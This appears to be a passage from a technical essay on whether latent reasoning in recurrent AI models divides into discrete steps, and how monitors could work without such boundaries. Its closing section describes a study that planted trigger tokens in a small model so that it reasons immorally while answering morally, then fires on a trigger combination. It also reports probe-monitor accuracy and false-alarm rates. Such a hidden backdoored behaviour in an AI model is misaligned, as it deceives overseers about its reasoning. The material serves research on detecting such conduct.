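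AI researchers can record a network's trajectory with almost no measurement noise, so they have to decide whether the observed motion divides into stretches, rather than infer whether a jump is hidden by noise.

### Metastability

A system is metastable if it lingers in one pattern and then moves quickly to another. According to Brinkman and colleagues, a deterministic system can do this by lingering near a saddle point, which attracts the state from some directions and repels it in others.

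Suppose the state's distance from a saddle along the repelling direction starts at 0.001 and doubles in every loop, until the state reaches its next resting place at a distance of 1. The distance stays below 0.1 for six loops and passes 0.9 by the tenth. If it started at 0.000001, the state would stay near the saddle for about ten more loops, but the move to the next resting place would take just as long.

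The same doubling rule applies the whole time, so the computation doesn't switch at an exact loop. A researcher could still use the crossing as an approximate boundary, because it is short compared with the wait. If every crossing took as long as the waits on either side, the placement of a boundary would be largely arbitrary.

### The case for boundaries

Recursive puzzle solvers provide the best evidence of metastability in latent reasoning. HRM's hidden state stays near a wrong answer and then jumps, and TRM's slow state changes most at the step that solves the puzzle.

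Models that reason in text show similar signs. *Chaos in reason* (2026) uses recurrence plots, which mark every pair of moments at which the hidden states are close together. Blocks along the diagonal show that the state stays in one region and then jumps to another, often when the text changes subject. But each new word is also a new input, so the text may cause the jumps. The plots also count the closest 3% of pairs as "close", so they always contain some recurrences, and it would help to compare the blocks with those from a smooth control.

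Tasks with distinct intermediate results should provide natural units, and some recurrent models organise their states around them. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) trained a recurrent model to read strings of nested brackets, a task that requires remembering which brackets are still open. The model's trajectory returned to similar states whenever the task repeated, and a linear readout recovered the open brackets more accurately than in models without the same fast and slow loops. In a game where an agent must find a key and open a door, the states clustered around task-relevant events.

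Here too, new inputs arrive throughout the computation, so the boundaries could come from the input. CODI and Huginn, however, receive the whole question before latent reasoning begins. The stronger evidence for steps in these models is that researchers can replace an intermediate result and predict the new answer, as in the chains of stored facts. This shows that the results are distinct units of content, but a model can pass from one to the next without a sudden change in its hidden state.

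### The case against boundaries

Each loop is a step of the architecture, but the update rule doesn't group loops into larger steps, such as separating loops 1 to 9 from loop 10. Any such grouping has to come from the path of the hidden state. Blayney and colleagues found a cycle of processing stages within each loop. This cycle is the easiest repeating structure to see, but it doesn't help identify these groups, because in models that settle, the cycle continues long after the answer has stopped changing.

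The form of the motion may not depend on the task either. Park and Rusch cite work by Kim in which looped transformers with the same architecture, training objective and performance settled into different kinds of motion. A segmentation based on movement could therefore give two models different numbers of "steps" if one model's hidden state orbits and the other's comes to rest, even when both solve the same problems equally well.

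Placing a boundary across the whole state also assumes that all of it changes together. In Huginn, different tokens settle at different loops. In the stored-fact models, one entity is still readable while the next is forming. If a latent position holds several candidates, a model may drop one and keep working on the others. A boundary at a single loop would then fall in the middle of several computations.

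These objections are strong against boundaries that divide the whole state but much weaker against a boundary for one token or one result, because results can overlap and still each have a clear beginning.

### A separate boundary for each result

On this intermediate view, a segmentation is a set of intervals that may overlap. For the pen problem, it might look like this:

| Result | Becomes readable | Stops being readable |
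| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | Loops 3–4 | Loops 12–13 |
| 7 | Loops 9–10 | Still readable at loop 32 |

Loops 10 to 12 belong to both the first calculation and the second, so no single loop separates them. The researcher can still say when each result appeared and how long the transition took.

The brain recordings support this way of describing a computation, since LIP and the colliculus had different dynamics during the same decision. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) went further and separated the end of a decision from its content. They trained monkeys to make one eye movement when they had finished deciding and a later one to report what they had decided. The end of a model's computation and its content are likewise worth tracking separately.

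The drawback is that the researcher has to know which results to look for. A probe for the 12 would miss a step nobody expected, which an algorithm that segments the whole state could in principle find.

### Comparing gradual and discrete models

The tests below apply to the whole state and to the readout of a single result. It is best to test both, because a result can appear abruptly while the whole state moves smoothly.

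*On the Relation of State Space Models and Hidden Markov Models* (2026) contrasts hidden Markov models with classical state space models, in which the unobserved condition is a continuous quantity that evolves gradually. For the readout of one result, both possibilities fit into a single formula:

y_t = a + (b − a) / (1 + exp(−(t − τ)/w))

Here y_t is the probe's score after loop t, a and b are its levels before and after the transition, τ is the midpoint and w sets the width. The score takes 2 ln 9 × w, or about 4.4w, loops to go from 10% to 90% of the way from a to b. That is less than one loop when w is 0.2 and almost nine when w is 2. As w approaches zero, the curve becomes a step.

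Estimating w avoids having to choose between "ramp" and "step", a choice the LIP dispute suggests is often too crude. The formula also lets the gradual model start at any time and level off at both ends, which the original ramping model could not do.

The researcher should estimate the levels and the range of widths on some problems and test the predictions on others. The midpoint will differ between test problems. Choosing the best midpoint for each would use the test data, so the researcher should average each model's predictions over the possible midpoints. If neither model predicts well, the comparison provides little evidence about boundaries.

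The recording has to be fine enough to distinguish a gradual change from a jump. CODI has only six latent positions, so a gradual change between two of them looks the same as a jump.

### Running the algorithm on smooth surrogates

A surrogate is an artificial trajectory that shares chosen properties of a real one but has no boundaries by construction. For a recording that runs from x_first to x_last, a simple choice is a bowed curve:

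s(u) = x_first + u(x_last − x_first) + A sin(πu) v

Here u runs from 0 to 1, and v is a unit vector perpendicular to the line between the endpoints. The researcher adjusts A until the curve is as long as the real path. If the endpoints are 10 apart and the path length is 12, A is about 3. A path with many turns needs several such waves in different directions.

As in the simulations for setting a penalty, the artificial moves along the curve should shrink as smoothly as the real ones. If real and artificial data differ in any property that the algorithm responds to, the comparison may measure that property instead of the boundaries. The extra 10 spikes per second in the LIP simulation illustrate this risk.

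The researcher runs the same algorithm, with the same settings, on the real trajectories and the surrogates. If it finds at least one boundary in 60% of the real trajectories and 55% of the surrogates, most of its boundaries are probably false. For a single trajectory, the researcher can measure how much the best boundary improves the fit and compare this with the improvement in, say, 999 surrogates. An improvement larger than in 950 of them would be unusual for smooth motion of this kind.

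### Comparing dwell and transition times

Brinkman and colleagues expect a good hidden Markov model of neural activity to have fast transitions between states that last. For an AI model, the researcher can check this in the recorded vectors instead of the fitted probabilities, which can make a gradual change look sharp. If m₁ and m₂ are the average states of two neighbouring segments, the progress from one to the other is

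p_t = (x_t − m₁) · (m₂ − m₁) / ‖m₂ − m₁‖²

The value p is 0 at the first average and 1 at the second. Points with p between 0.1 and 0.9 belong to the transition. The eight-point step series used earlier has no transition points, while the ramp, which the algorithm also splits in the middle, has four among its eight points.

There is no accepted cut-off for the ratio of dwell time to transition time. Ten-loop segments with one-loop transitions would be convincing evidence of boundaries, but four-loop segments with four-loop transitions would not. The method must also not force the segments to be long. A minimum duration, like the 50 milliseconds that Benozzo and colleagues required, removes doubtful segments, but long dwell times are then partly due to the rule.

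### Checking agreement across methods and seeds

A real boundary should stay in about the same place when the researcher changes the segmentation method, but some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two methods each place three boundaries among the 31 gaps between Huginn's loops, and boundaries at most one gap apart count as agreeing. The first method's three boundaries and the gaps next to them cover up to nine gaps, so a boundary placed at random would agree with one of them up to 29% of the time.

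Methods can also agree because they make the same mistake. PELT with a squared-error cost and a hidden Markov model with fixed means both divide smooth convergence into flat pieces. Agreement between either method and a model that allows motion within each segment is more informative.

The random seed matters at three stages. The segmentation model can start from different guesses, Huginn can start from different noise, and the AI model can be retrained from different initial weights. Luo and colleagues tested the first by refitting their segmentation model from different initialisations and with different divisions of the data. Retraining the AI model takes the most compute, but only retraining can show whether a boundary pattern comes from the task or from one trained network.

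### Results that would count against boundaries

The clearest evidence against boundaries would be if a gradual model predicted new trajectories at least as well as a discrete one, and the algorithm found about as many boundaries in the surrogates as in the real data. Long transitions and boundaries whose positions depend on the method would strengthen the case. If this pattern held for the whole state but not for individual results, the intermediate view would be right. If it also held for individual results, on tasks with known steps and enough loops to resolve them, it would be better to stop looking for segments in that model.

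A failed segmentation is weak evidence that the trajectory has no boundaries, because the method may have used the wrong layer, combined tokens whose hidden states change at different times, or assumed the wrong kind of regime.

### Monitoring without boundaries

A monitor can do without definite boundaries. One option is to report the probability of a boundary at each point. In a fitted hidden Markov model, the probability that the regime changes between t and t + 1 is

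b_t = 1 − Σ_i ξ_t(i, i)

where ξ_t(i, i) is the probability of being in regime i at both points. With the two-regime model used earlier, the step series has a 77% probability of a change at the jump. In the ramp, the highest value anywhere is 28%, with 23% and 19% on either side. A reader can see that the first series has a well-placed boundary and the second doesn't, although the most probable path has one switch in each.

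Another option is to score overlapping windows. Windows of eight loops that start every four loops cover a 32-loop run with seven windows. An event at the edge of one window usually falls well inside another, so the monitor doesn't have to locate the start of the event. But each window adds another chance of a false alarm. If every window had a 1% false-alarm rate, up to 7% of harmless runs would trigger at least one.

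A monitor can also score single positions or the whole trajectory. Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, tested this approach on misaligned reasoning, using a version of GPT-2 trained with Coconut's method. The training data came from 12,000 short social scenarios, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning. Ramjee added two trigger tokens. The first paired immoral reasoning with a moral answer, and the second allowed an immoral answer only if the first was also present:

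| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Moral answers in testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Moral | 94.2% |
| First only | Immoral | 91.7% |
| Second only | Moral | 93.8% |
| Both | Immoral | 12.4% |

With only the first trigger, the model's answers look harmless, but adding the second makes most of them immoral. The design gives researchers a known hidden condition to detect without interpreting the latent states.

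Ramjee trained a linear probe at each of six latent positions to separate prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the second. The probe then had to separate prompts with only the first trigger from prompts with none, where the answers are almost equally moral:

| Latent position | Accuracy on the training comparison | Accuracy on the new comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 97.2% | 89.4% |
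| 2 | 96.8% | 84.7% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| 4 | 93.4% | 71.2% |
| 5 | 91.2% | 64.8% |
| 6 | 88.7% | 58.3% |

The monitor works best at the first position and needs no segments. Its accuracy falls by 4.7 to 7.1 points at every later position, without a sudden drop. Ramjee interprets this decline as planning followed by suppression, which suggests two phases. The decline could be one gradual change, or an average over problems that switch at different positions. The first LIP recordings had the same ambiguity. Plotting the probe's score for individual problems would help to distinguish these two explanations.

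The probe may also be detecting the trigger itself. In both comparisons, the first trigger is present in only one group, so a trace of that token could be enough to tell the groups apart. That trace could also fade over the six positions. A control trigger that has no effect on the reasoning would test this. Ramjee notes that GPT-2 is small and that misalignment that arises without a planted trigger may look different.

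A monitor for the whole trajectory could feed all six states into one classifier, which would learn to give the early positions more weight. Adding up six separate scores would be less reliable, because neighbouring states share much of their information. Labelling each position "safe" or "unsafe" before combining them would also be a mistake. In *Continuous Energy Landscape Model for Analyzing Brain State Transitions*, Tran, Razavi and colleagues (2026) found that a model of brain activity that kept the full signal recovered the transitions between states better than one that first reduced each region to active or inactive. This held even for simulated data from a switching system, where the regimes were discrete.

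Accuracy on balanced test data exaggerates how useful such a monitor would be in practice. Suppose one run in 1,000 is misaligned and the 89.4% accuracy applies equally to both kinds of run. The monitor would raise about 107 alarms per 1,000 runs, and on average fewer than one would be genuine. Reviewers could still use it to choose which runs to examine, but without segments they would not know which calculation or inference to check.
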